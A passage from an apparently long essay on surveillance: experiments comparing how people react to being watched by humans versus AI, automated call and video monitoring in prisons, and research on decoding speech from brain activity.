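*Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) tested whether being watched affects how quickly people notice a face, which they can't easily control. The researchers recruited 54 students at an Australian university. Students in the watched group first saw a live picture of the testing booth on a screen in the next room and signed a form agreeing to the monitoring. They then sat alone in the booth with cameras pointed at their body, face and hand. The other students did the same task without cameras.

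Each student looked through mirrors that showed one eye a flickering coloured pattern and the other a photograph of a face that soon grew clearer. People shown such images see only the pattern at first and become aware of the face after a few seconds. The students pressed a key to report which side the face was on. When the face looked straight at them, the watched students took 2.87 seconds on average and the others took 3.65. Both groups were slower with faces that looked away, but the gap between them was about the same (3.16 seconds against 3.93).

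The watched students might have pressed the key faster just to please the researchers, so the team repeated the task with 42 new students and striped patterns instead of faces. Watched students were not noticeably faster this time, taking 3.81 seconds compared with 3.86 for unwatched students. But this check can't rule out an effect as large as the one for faces, because with so few students the results were compatible with a difference of almost a second in either direction.

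The watched students reported no more anxiety after the task than before it. Nearly all rated the feeling of being watched as mild, and all thought it had not affected their performance. If the effect is real, surveillance can change people in ways that a questionnaire would miss, and most of the evidence from homes and wards comes from questionnaires and interviews. However, 18 of the 24 students in the unwatched group also reported at least a mild feeling of being watched.

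The paper's abstract gives 24 watched students and 30 others, but its methods section reverses these figures. The methods section is probably right, because the results mention 26 watched students. The researchers also say they excluded anyone who scored above 39 for general anxiety, yet they report an average of 47.9 in both groups. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it much. Also, noticing a face three-quarters of a second sooner is not obviously a harm. Seymour and colleagues point out that people with schizophrenia who believe others are watching them are also unusually sensitive to gaze, but the students in this experiment were not ill.

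### Eye trackers and pictures of eyes

People also change where they look when they think an eye tracker is recording their gaze. *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (Wong and Stephen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which Risko and Kingstone left 24 students in a room with a swimsuit calendar. Students wearing an eye tracker glanced at the calendar less than students filmed with a hidden camera. In a follow-up, students who wore the tracker but believed it was off behaved much like those without one.

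Wong and Stephen showed 63 students in Malaysia silent videos of people talking and of objects such as a bouncing ball. Two webcams with an eye-tracker company's stickers sat on top of the screen. Half the students believed the webcams were recording their gaze. The others saw the webcams' lights go off and believed the researchers would record only their answers. A tracker built into the screen recorded everyone's gaze.

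The students who thought the cameras were on spent less time looking at people's bodies and more at their faces, though the effect on looking at bodies was small and only just statistically significant. They looked less at women's eyes and more at their mouths, perhaps because many East Asian societies discourage prolonged eye contact. They looked at the objects in the same way as the other students, and were about as good at recognising faces later.

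An eye tracker is a machine, but the students may have expected a researcher to look at the recordings, which is how Wong and Stephen explain the effect. They also cite an experiment in which the effect of wearing a tracker faded within ten minutes but returned when the researchers drew attention to the device. Hannah, who filmed at home for the American study, similarly described repeatedly forgetting her camera and then remembering it.

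Seymour and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Dear, Dutton and Fox, which found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent, even though they record nothing, compared with 16 per cent for cameras. The comparison is rough, since the pictures and cameras may be used in different places and against different offences. But it suggests that people respond strongly to signs of a human onlooker, whether or not there is one. A machine without a face might therefore bother them less, at least until it starts giving them instructions.

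### An AI that wanted more ideas

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, first asked 107 Americans to write about a time when a person had monitored and evaluated them and a time when AI had. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their autonomy lower under the AI (2.81) than under the person (3.32), and reported a stronger wish to avoid, criticise or trick the AI (3.54 against 2.93). The remembered occasions may have differed in many other ways, so the team then ran experiments.

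In the next study, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. Some groups believed that a research assistant was following their work, and others believed that an AI was. The "AI" was only a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for one part of the park. Students in the AI groups averaged 6.1 attractions, and those in the research assistant groups averaged 8.4. When the researchers asked for comments on the study, 31 per cent of students in the AI groups criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

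The assistant had spoken the message and been out of the virtual room for part of the time, while the "AI" had stayed and written its message. The team removed these differences in a third study, with 117 students. Both watchers now appeared as a name without a picture, stayed throughout and sent written messages. The gap narrowed, but the AI group still had fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). Seven of the 60 students in the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 in the human group. The AI group also felt less autonomous, but this did not explain why they had fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that these students may have found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating.

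None of the groups worked unwatched, so it is unclear whether the AI held the students back or the human spurred them on.

Schlund and Zitek think people expect an algorithm to misread them. A student staring into space may be thinking hard, and she probably assumes a person would realise this. She may be wrong, because people overestimate how well others can read their intentions, but the belief still makes her feel freer. When an algorithm monitors her, she feels she has to look busy. One student who had taken exams under monitoring software said she tried to "become like a mannequin". In a news release by Dean (2024), *Study*, Zitek says the problem arises when people feel that an evaluation comes "straight from the data" and they cannot add any context.

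Some students complained that the AI was inaccurate, and they were right, because every group got the same message whatever it had done. The students with a human watcher had as much reason to complain but rarely did.

### When no human sees the result

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 participants in total and found that people preferred being tracked by a machine to being tracked by a human. In one experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test and text them advice. Both versions would record the same things, such as how long the students spent on each question, but in one a human analyst would also work on the data. About 79 per cent chose the version without the analyst.

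In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers from companies that used badges to track employees' social interactions. The offers differed only in whether an algorithm or a person controlled the badges. The students liked the company with the algorithm better (3.54 against 2.66 out of 7). They expected to feel more autonomous there and to worry less about what others thought of them. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the study with a third company that did no tracking, people liked that one best.

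People viewed tracking by an algorithm more favourably than tracking by a person, but they viewed no tracking most favourably. In a later experiment, 1,063 people imagined working for a firm that tracked them in one of several ways or not at all. The share who liked their situation was 82 per cent with no tracking, 47 per cent when an algorithm analysed the data, and about 41 per cent when a person did.

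The two teams' results are hardest to reconcile where both varied the purpose of the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. The analysis served either to evaluate them or to give them feedback that would help them develop. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed people to imagine wearing a tracking badge, with the data going either into personnel decisions or only into feedback for the wearer. The average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

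| | Person analyses | Algorithm analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, sense of autonomy: evaluation | 2.85 | 2.49 |
| Schlund and Zitek, sense of autonomy: development | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance: personnel decisions | 2.59 | 2.91 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance: feedback only | 2.81 | 3.28 |

In the call centre experiment, people felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a human only when the purpose was to evaluate them. When the purpose was development, they felt slightly more autonomous under the algorithm, but that difference could easily be chance. Their intention to quit followed a similar pattern, though the difference between algorithm and human was not quite statistically significant even when the purpose was evaluation. In the badge experiment, people preferred the algorithm even when the company would use its analysis in decisions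 about staff.

Both teams found that purpose mattered. In the call centre, changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development raised the sense of autonomy by 0.69 points, while replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator raised it by 0.36. All eight averages were below 4, the middle of the scale, so people disliked even the mildest arrangement.

### The interviewer in the computer

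People may also tell a machine things they would keep from a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had volunteers talk to an animated woman on a screen, who asked about their sleep and other symptoms and nodded as she listened. The researchers told some volunteers that the character was an AI, and others that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what the volunteers heard, a person controlled the character in some interviews and a computer did in others.

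Volunteers who believed a computer was operating the character they talked to reported less fear of being judged badly than those who believed a person was (16.5 points against 18.6). They also scored lower on a scale of trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was really operating the character made no difference to either score. Everyone saw the same face, so the difference must have come from the volunteers' beliefs about who was behind it. One said afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, who believed the character was an AI, said that a human being "would be judgmental".

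These scores don't show how much anyone revealed. A news story in USC Today, published by the researchers' university, reports that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human observer was listening, and cites a journal article by members of the same team. An older meta-analysis of computer questionnaires also found that people disclose more to a computer, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour.

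Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. They excluded several kinds of participant, including people who had not believed what they were told about the interviewer. Excluding them was reasonable in a study about belief, but the two groups may then have differed in other ways, such as how trusting they were.

The volunteers' sense of safety was also partly mistaken, because the researchers had their answers and a person was listening live to some of the supposedly automatic interviews. The Finnish households, by contrast, thought hard about who might see their recordings later. People who consider where a machine's records will go might confide in it much less.

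### Judgement and misreading

The results are fairly consistent with each other if people fear that a human watcher will think badly of them and that a machine will misjudge them. Which fear is stronger should then depend on what is at stake. A patient might find it easier to tell a computer than a nurse about her drinking, but still want a nurse to decide whether it should delay her discharge.

This would explain why the computer interviewer did well. The volunteers had embarrassing things to talk about and would face no consequences if the interviewer misunderstood them. The students on Zoom had nothing embarrassing to hide, but they got a reprimand that seemed to ignore their thinking. Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants judged a system from a description, before it had made any mistakes about them.

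The badge experiment is harder to explain, because a misreading there could have kept people from being promoted. Perhaps it matters who makes the final decision. With the badges, the algorithm analysed the data but the company made the decisions, so people may have imagined a manager who would listen to an explanation. In the call centre, the algorithm's analysis was itself the evaluation. No experiment has varied who makes the decision separately from other factors, and the two teams also asked somewhat different questions.

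More recent work still treats misreading as important. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), which covers people who do paid tasks online, argues that "decontextualization" is a key mechanism in how workers respond to algorithmic monitoring. Comparable experiments with the AI models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Schlund and Zitek note that they ran their studies before ChatGPT was released. People who have since had long conversations with an AI may no longer assume that it will misread them.

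### A watcher that understands and has power

Suppose a woman living under an AI custodian skips breakfast for three days. A crude system might record this as illness or protest and send someone to her room. If she expects that, she may eat when she isn't hungry, much as the exam student sat still. A better system would work out that she is grieving for her sister and leave her alone. If it got such things right for years, she would have little reason to keep fearing that it would misread her.

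But she would have to notice that the custodian was right. The Zoom students disliked an AI that did not exist, so their reaction depended on what they believed about machines. A custodian could therefore understand someone well without convincing her that it did. Being understood can also harm her. If she was skipping breakfast to save bread for a neighbour who was being punished, a crude system's mistake about her appetite would have protected her. She would lose that protection under a system that always understood her.

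The fear of judgement seems more likely to persist under an AI custodian. It is partly a fear of what the watcher will do, and the interviewer in the computer had almost no power over the volunteers. Raveendhran and Fast found some sign that the watcher's position matters. Among people who disliked being tracked, those tracked by a colleague in human resources were slightly more inclined to quit than those tracked by a stranger at another company, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. A custodian that controlled someone's food and doors would have far more power over her than a colleague would.

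Another part is the thought of being judged badly. Raveendhran and Fast cite research suggesting that people see technology as lacking the kind of mind that can judge. That may be hard to believe of a system that talks, remembers last year's quarrel and correctly guesses why someone is upset. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who spoke with an animated character became more concerned over time with making a good impression, while patients who used a text-based system became less concerned. The relief people felt at talking to "only a computer" may not last once the computer seems like a person, though dread isn't inevitable, since many believers take comfort in an all-seeing God.

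A custodian could truthfully say that it watches people to help them, and that kind of purpose softened reactions in the call centre. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an organisation promises such a purpose and then uses the data to evaluate people. A custodian would find it hard to keep helping people separate from evaluating them. If it learned from someone's conversations that he was planning to hurt a neighbour, it would presumably act, and everyone else would then know that it used conversations in this way.

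### Can a machine invade privacy?

The experiments measure how people react to a machine, but a person's reaction may overstate or understate what they lose. In December 2005 the American judge Richard Posner argued in the *Washington Post* for a very large programme of government surveillance. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, quotes his central claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Computers would first search the data for names, telephone numbers and other details that might interest intelligence officers. Posner thought this protected privacy because a computer is not sentient and its sifting would keep most private data from human readers.

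In the *Warshak* case, a US appeals court took a similar view of email, stating that a computer scanning millions of emails for viruses or pornography does not invade anyone's privacy interest in the emails' content. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes this statement and asks whether a computer's handling of data really differs from a person's.

Posner's view matches common sense about spam filters. A spam filter reads every message, but few people object to it as they would to a postman who opened every letter. They would have reason to object just as strongly if reading by a machine were as bad as reading by a person.

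Intelligence officers use computers to find messages they want to read. Suppose they have time to read 1,000 of the million messages sent each day. If they choose at random, each message has a 0.1 per cent chance of being read by a human. If a computer instead finds 2,000 messages containing a certain word and the officers read half of them, a message with the word has a 50 per cent chance of being read, and the others have none. Posner is right that most people are now less likely to have a human read their messages, but a message containing the word is 500 times as likely to be read as before, even if a novelist or a joking teenager wrote it. The officers' lack of time used to protect people, and the computer has removed that protection for those the officers are looking for.

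Officials also choose which word the computer sifts for. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) agrees that computers aren't sentient, but says that bureaucratic snoops tend to put everyone under surveillance because they can. Unless the computer deletes the messages it has sifted, officials can search them again next year for a new word. If privacy is a matter of control, people have lost some of it even if no officer ever reads their messages, because they can no longer prevent an officer from doing so.

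In *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that people respond to human-like machines as if someone were present. In his view, a talking device at home can therefore spoil their solitude by making them feel observed and evaluated, even if it passes no information to anyone.

The evidence partly supports Calo's psychological claim. Pictures of eyes changed people's behaviour, and so did webcams that weren't tracking anyone. But people who saw the same animated interviewer felt less afraid when they believed no human was behind it. A human-like appearance therefore doesn't by itself determine how strongly people feel observed, and an honest explanation of what a machine does might make them feel less observed.

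The feeling of being observed is both too narrow and too broad to serve as a general account of privacy. The undiscovered camera is a problem here, as it was for Reiman, because its victim feels nothing but has plainly lost privacy if the owner can watch the recordings. A picture of eyes on a wall may make her feel observed, although nobody has learned anything about her. Calo described a real harm that Posner's argument overlooks, but it differs from the harm Posner's critics feared.

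Posner's argument assumes that people decide what to do after a machine sifts the data, so someone whose data never reaches an officer has nothing to worry about. An AI custodian might act without any officers. If it decided by itself which doors to open, keeping its records from human readers would not protect the people it watched, because the custodian would already have read everything and could act on it. A woman whose custodian could act on her first careless remark would lose the freedom to try out opinions that Westin valued, even if the custodian were not sentient.

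## Prisons that use automated monitoring

Several American companies already sell prisons software that sifts telephone calls much as Posner imagined. Hong Kong uses software mainly to monitor prisoners' bodies, and England uses it mainly to forecast their behaviour. Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the companies and governments behind them.

### Calls and messages in American prisons

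American prisons have long recorded prisoners' calls, but staff had time to listen to only a few. In 2017 LEO Technologies began marketing Verus, a program that searches the recordings automatically. Many of the big prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service, according to The Marshall Project (2025). *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*, published in the trade magazine Correctional News in May 2026, reported that Verus would also cover the federal prisons.

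Verus takes calls and messages from a prison's existing systems and transcribes speech with an Amazon service. It searches the text for threats, coded language and links between people, as described in Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. In federal prisons it is supposed to flag signs of gang activity, smuggling and suicide risk, among other things. LEO Technologies also sends investigators to its customers' prisons to collect local slang for the database, according to ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls*.

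In July 2026 the company added Verus Voice AI, which recognises people by their voices. Prisoners place calls with a personal identification number (PIN), and they sometimes share, trade or steal these numbers. A prisoner who used someone else's PIN had some anonymity, because the prison recorded the call under the wrong name. The new program alerts staff when the voice doesn't match the PIN. LEO Technologies (2026) says that qualified staff review each finding before anyone acts on it. But Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, points out that the company also invites agencies, on its product page, to upload any voice sample and search for matches across all conversations, which could include the voices of people outside prison.

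A companion product, Vision AI, analyses video from the cameras a prison already has. LEO says it can identify people by face and walk, map who spends time with whom, and detect fights, falls and "isolation". LEO also claims it can recognise facial expressions that mean an attack is about to happen, and visible signs of severe depression. If the isolation alert works as advertised, a man might attract attention by going off to be alone.

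LEO's larger rival, Securus Technologies, has trained AI models on prisoners' recorded calls. It trained one of them on seven years of calls from Texas state prisons, according to Futurism. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said in an interview quoted by Scripps News that the company's tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". The tool analyzes only calls and messages, so it can't detect a crime that a prisoner thinks about but never mentions. Prisoners pay for the calls. Prison Phone Justice notes that they know the prison records their calls but probably don't know that the recordings train a model.

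Securus will also supply tablets to every federal prisoner, under a contract announced in July 2026. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Awards Tablet Contract* (2026) says the tablets will carry messages and video services, and that prison shop orders and request forms will move from paper to digital systems. This will make a request to see the chaplain, for example, easy to search, when a paper form would probably have ended up in a drawer. Sales of calls, music and other services to prisoners will pay for the contract.

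### How often the software is right

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Verus or of Securus's models on real prison calls. The evidence is better for transcription, which the rest of the monitoring depends on. Pullen (2025), a law student, cites a study of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, which found invented text in about 1 per cent of transcriptions. In 38 per cent of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it added violence. She calculates that if the roughly two million people in American prisons and jails each made one call, 20,000 of the transcripts would contain invented text. By the same arithmetic, about 7,600 would contain harmful invented text. Verus uses Amazon's tool instead of Whisper, so its rate could be higher or lower.

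Ordinary transcription mistakes are more common than invented text. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) reports error rates of 50 per cent or more for existing speech recognition models on police radio. Prison phone calls are probably easier to transcribe. But one of Whisper's most frequent errors was to write "twenty" for "two", which could change the meaning of a call about a debt.

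The errors also affect some groups more than others. Input cites a 2020 Stanford and Georgetown study that found transcription particularly poor for Black speakers. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias, reports that commercial transcription in job interviews was less accurate for people speaking a second language. A prisoner from either group would be more likely to have a mistranscribed statement in his file.

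Even accurate software would raise many false alarms, because few calls concern a crime. Suppose a jail records 10,000 calls a week and people plan crimes in ten of them. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100 calls. Staff get about 109 alerts, of which nine are right. They can throw out the false ones by listening to every flagged recording, but they would overhear about 100 innocent conversations. If they only skim the transcripts, they may repeat the software's mistakes.

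Calls between prisoners and their lawyers should not be monitored. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, says in *This Call Will Be Recorded, Monitored, and Used Against You* that limited monitoring used to leave out most of these calls, but mass monitoring now routinely captures them. The group also warns that keyword searches take innocent remarks out of context.

### Wristbands and cameras in Hong Kong

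Hong Kong's prison department ran more than 40 trials of new equipment in its prisons before choosing Tai Tam Gap as its first "smart prison", according to The Standard's *First smart prison at Tai tam*. The plan included wristbands that record prisoners' heart rates and locations, and cameras linked to software that analyses the footage. Biometric Update's *Biometrics and AI vision technologies deployed in Hong Kong and UK prisons* reported in 2019 that the video system alerts officers if its analysis indicates that prisoners are fighting or attempting suicide. The officers then decide what to do.

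The department has also planned facial recognition to follow prisoners' movements and sensors under hospital mattresses to detect their heartbeats (The Standard, *Smart prisons to track inmates every move*). Slides from a lecture published by UNAFEI (2021), a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Japan, also describe lockers that prisoners open with their wristbands and kiosks where they order from the canteen. Their stated purpose was to teach prisoners to manage their own affairs. Such a locker could also record each time its owner opened it, which would make it a poor stash in Goffman's sense. The slides list "prediction" and "early detection" among the system's ultimate goals.

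Officials say the technology will make prisons safer and ease the load on overworked staff, many of whom quit. Figures for false alarms or missed fights are hard to find, so there is little basis for judging whether it does. A reader's letter in the South China Morning Post, *How well do ‘smart prisons’ protect inmate privacy and mental health?*, complained that there were cameras even in restrooms and that the public knew too little about how constant surveillance affected prisoners' minds. In July 2026 the department renewed its agreement with the city's science park for another three years, according to HKSTP (2026), which runs the park. Under the agreement, the park helps the department find more products for its prisons.

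### Forecasting violence in England and Wales

The main British program uses a prisoner's age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents he may be involved in over the next year. It doesn't watch anyone directly. Every prison has had access to it since 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Staff combine the estimate with other information to decide whom to support or watch more closely, and Civil Service World's *'AI for all'* says the estimate also helps them decide which category of prison should hold a prisoner.

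The ministry reports that staff find the tool useful, but this does not mean they find it accurate. An estimate based on recorded behaviour may also be partly self-confirming. Suppose two men shove someone in the dinner queue equally often, but officers watch the first more closely because his estimate is higher. The officers will record more of the first man's shoves, which will raise his next estimate further.

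A different ministry system, which predicts reoffending, suggests how the records themselves can go wrong. A former prisoner called it "a classic case of 'garbage in, garbage out'", and Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reported in 2025 that prisoners had been unable to challenge falsehoods stored in it.

The ministry has also tried software that scans phones seized from prisoners and flags messages that may be useful intelligence. In the trial, it analysed more than eight million messages from 33,000 phones. The UK government promoted the tool in 2025, but the case studies in the ministry's 2026 progress report do not include it, so its current status is unclear. In August 2026 the ministry began testing fingerprint checks in a few prisons, mainly to avoid releasing the wrong people.

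### What it costs to read everything

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and three English words make about four tokens. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated that people speak about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, processing all of those words would cost about four cents. A later, larger count put the average nearer 13,000 words, which would lower the cost to about three and a half cents. Some models cost several times as much. At $10 per million tokens, processing 16,000 words would cost about 21 cents.

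These figures exclude the cost of microphones, storage, transcription and video. The federal contract gives a rough idea of a real price. It comes to $106 million over five years for about 150,000 federal prisoners, or about 39 cents per prisoner per day. That covers transcription and translation, but only of calls and messages, which are a small part of what most prisoners say.

Machine reading lowers the cost of reviewing old records even more. LEO says Verus has processed over 4.2 billion minutes of prisoners' communications, or 70 million hours. Listening to all of it would take 35,000 people a year of full-time work. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 840 billion tokens, and a model priced at $2 per million tokens could reread them for about $1.7 million. Searching them for a single word would cost far less.

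Authorities can therefore find a new use for an old call long after both speakers have forgotten it. During the pandemic, at least three American states used Verus to search calls for mentions of coronavirus, hoping to track outbreaks. In October 2026, the US immigration agency, ICE, was asking companies about software that would build voice profiles of its detainees from millions of archived calls, according to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026). The software would also profile people who had only answered the phone. When a company asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period.

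### What guards can no longer overlook

Tim Anderson, a senior vice president at LEO Technologies, says that with the new software "we're not relying on someone at a keyboard trying to catch exceptions". A program can attend to one person while still monitoring the others, which Bentham's inspector could not do. It also doesn't get bored, take bribes to lose recordings, or feel sorry for a man who says something stupid to his mother after a bad day.

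A guard can still overlook a small offence after an alert, as the guards Sykes studied did without alerts, but if the system records the alert, he may have to explain why he did nothing. Guards in England and Wales will also find it harder to ignore offences, because the government is extending mandatory body cameras to all uniformed staff who work with prisoners. The Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* presents this as a way to prevent mistaken releases, but the cameras also film offences that officers choose to ignore.

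The Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* presents this as a way to prevent mistaken releases, but an officer's body-worn camera also records what he chooses to ignore.

Prisoners may gain from some of this. Monitoring takes discretion away from cruel or corrupt guards as well as kind ones, and LEO says Vision AI can flag staff and prisoners who appear together in places where they shouldn't be. The company also projects that automatic headcounts would free 37.6 million staff hours a year across American prisons, leaving officers more time for rehabilitation, though a prison short of money might cut those hours instead.

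People still decide what the software looks for. Someone chose to search for coronavirus, and someone decides which slang is suspicious and how likely a match must be before the program raises an alert. The Star's *Crack down on US prison surveillance tech, rights groups urge* (2022) reports that documents from eight states led rights groups to complain that prisons had used Verus on conversations unrelated to safety or crime. A prisoner might once have learned which guard was lenient, but he is unlikely to meet the person who writes the search terms.

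### Swapped PINs and smuggled phones

Verus covers calls, messages and video, so two men talking quietly in a yard might appear on its map of who meets whom without their words being recorded. Hong Kong's wristbands can show that a man's heart is racing but not what he is afraid of. The English violence estimate uses only what staff have recorded, so it omits friendships and quarrels that no officer noticed. Prisoners in all three systems can also withhold information by keeping quiet.

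Some prisoners avoid the monitored channels. The 33,000 phones that staff seized in the British trial had let prisoners call or write without using the prison's own lines. Americans who swap PINs stay on the monitored line but hide who is speaking, though some prisoners give up their PINs under threat. Companies that advertise the detection of coded language evidently expect prisoners to use it.

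ABA Journal reports that other prisoners still make incriminating statements on the phone despite warnings that the prison is recording the call. They may have grown used to the warning, or they may assume that nobody will listen, which was often true in the past.

Constant scanning also affects the people prisoners call. Heather Bollin, who was engaged to a prisoner, told Reuters that the prospect was "very unsettling", according to Inverse. "What if I say something wrong on a call?" she asked. She didn't know which words the software would flag, so she could hardly avoid the risk by speaking carefully.

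## Machines that decode thoughts

Software that scans prisoners' calls collects nothing from a prisoner who stays silent, and even the strictest prisons could not observe what prisoners said silently to themselves. Researchers can now recover some silent speech from brain activity, but only from people who cooperate. Other systems estimate a person's feelings or intentions from their face, voice, pulse or writing. These systems do not require cooperation, but they are much less precise.

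### Sixteen hours in a scanner

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turned brain scans into continuous text. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain while a person lies inside a large magnet. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team used the recordings to model how each person's brain responded to the meanings of words. A language model then proposed word sequences for each new scan, and the program kept those whose predicted brain responses best matched the recorded one.

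The output was usually a paraphrase. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The volunteers also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify it from the decoded text. Choosing among five known stories is much easier than transcribing an unknown thought.

The decoder failed on anyone whose data it had not been trained on. Volunteers could also block it by naming animals in their heads or silently telling themselves a different story. Tang warned that this "could all change as technology gets better", Physics World reported.

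Decoders once needed long training for each person, but by 2025 the Texas researchers could adapt one to a new person in about an hour, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The person can watch silent films in the scanner, as *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* explains. Software compares their brain responses with those of people who saw the same films, and learns to convert one into the other. The person must still lie motionless and pay attention, so a keeper could hardly do this in secret or to someone who refused.

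*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, notes that a method needing less data from a person also reduces what that person has to agree to. It treats this as a future concern, because the results so far come from people who consented and were looking at real pictures. Some of those results may also be less impressive than they look. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) found that recent methods performed poorly on a different set of data, and that the pictures in the usual set were too alike to test whether a program could handle something new.

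### Inner speech from an implant

Electrodes inside the brain pick up a much clearer signal. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who could no longer speak clearly, three because of the disease ALS and one because of a stroke. All four already had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, as part of a trial of devices that turn attempted speech into text. Attempting to speak tires them, so devices that decode imagined speech could be easier to use.

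The researchers gave three of the four people sentences to say silently. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true sentence. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates for the three were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26 to 54 per cent. A rate of 26 per cent means about one mistake for every four words.

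In these people, inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on inner speech. An implant that a patient accepted for talking might therefore also pick up words the patient meant to keep private. Accuracy varies from person to person. In an early test described by The New York Times (2025), the computer did little better than guessing for one man but picked the right word more than 70 per cent of the time for another participant.

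Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One woman memorised a row of three arrows and copied it with a joystick. The researchers could decode the directions better than chance while she waited to move, but not when she had only one arrow to remember or when she saw the same movements as a drawing. She had probably been repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

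Free thought was far harder to decode. When the researchers asked people to think of a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. The researchers declined to publish the sentences because nobody could tell whether they reflected what the person had been thinking.

To prevent accidental disclosure, the team tested a password system in which the device ignored inner speech until the user silently said "chitty chitty bang bang". In a test with one participant, it detected the phrase with 98.75 per cent accuracy, which is consistent with one mistake in 80 attempts. For devices that decode attempted speech, the team instead trained the software to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recordings. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech implants, says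 that all such devices must decode only when the user intends to communicate.

These protections guard against accidental decoding when the device's operator is acting in the user's interest. Whoever controls the software could remove the password or train the program to transcribe inner speech instead of ignoring it, and the user might not be able to tell.

### What 2026 has added

Researchers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built a program called Brain2Qwerty that decodes what people type from brain activity recorded outside the skull. It works best with magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-like scanner detects the faint magnetic fields of active brain cells. Volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them without seeing the letters. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that with MEG the program got 29 per cent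 of the characters wrong on average. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses sensors on the scalp, is cheaper and easier to move, but an earlier draft of the research, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), put the error rate with EEG at 67 per cent.

In June 2026 Meta released a second version, trained on ten hours of typing from each of nine volunteers. Its average word error rate was 39 per cent, and 22 per cent for the best volunteer, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. But most of the signal came from the part of the brain that moves the fingers, so the program has nothing to decode when a person isn't typing. A camera over the keyboard would capture typed text more accurately.

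A more basic problem with decoding spontaneous thought is that researchers need to train the decoder on brain recordings paired with the right words, and nobody can supply the right words for someone's spontaneous inner monologue. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, therefore used reading as a substitute. One volunteer read about 240,000 words, shown one at a time, over roughly 49 hours. The right word was among the decoder's ten best guesses more often than chance would predict. Each doubling of the data improved the results by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. More hours of reading would therefore probably help, but the decoder might still fail when the person daydreamed.

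*Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) avoids part of this problem. Its method converts brain activity during imagined speech into the activity expected if the person had heard the words, then applies a decoder trained on listening. It recovered imagined words better than chance from people whose data was not used in training, which weakens one of the safeguards of 2023. But a decoder can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time. Results with EEG also need more checking. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (November 2026) tests one deep-learning decoder on three sets of inner-speech recordings and reports that no earlier published work had tested any such decoder on more than one.

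### Guessing from the outside

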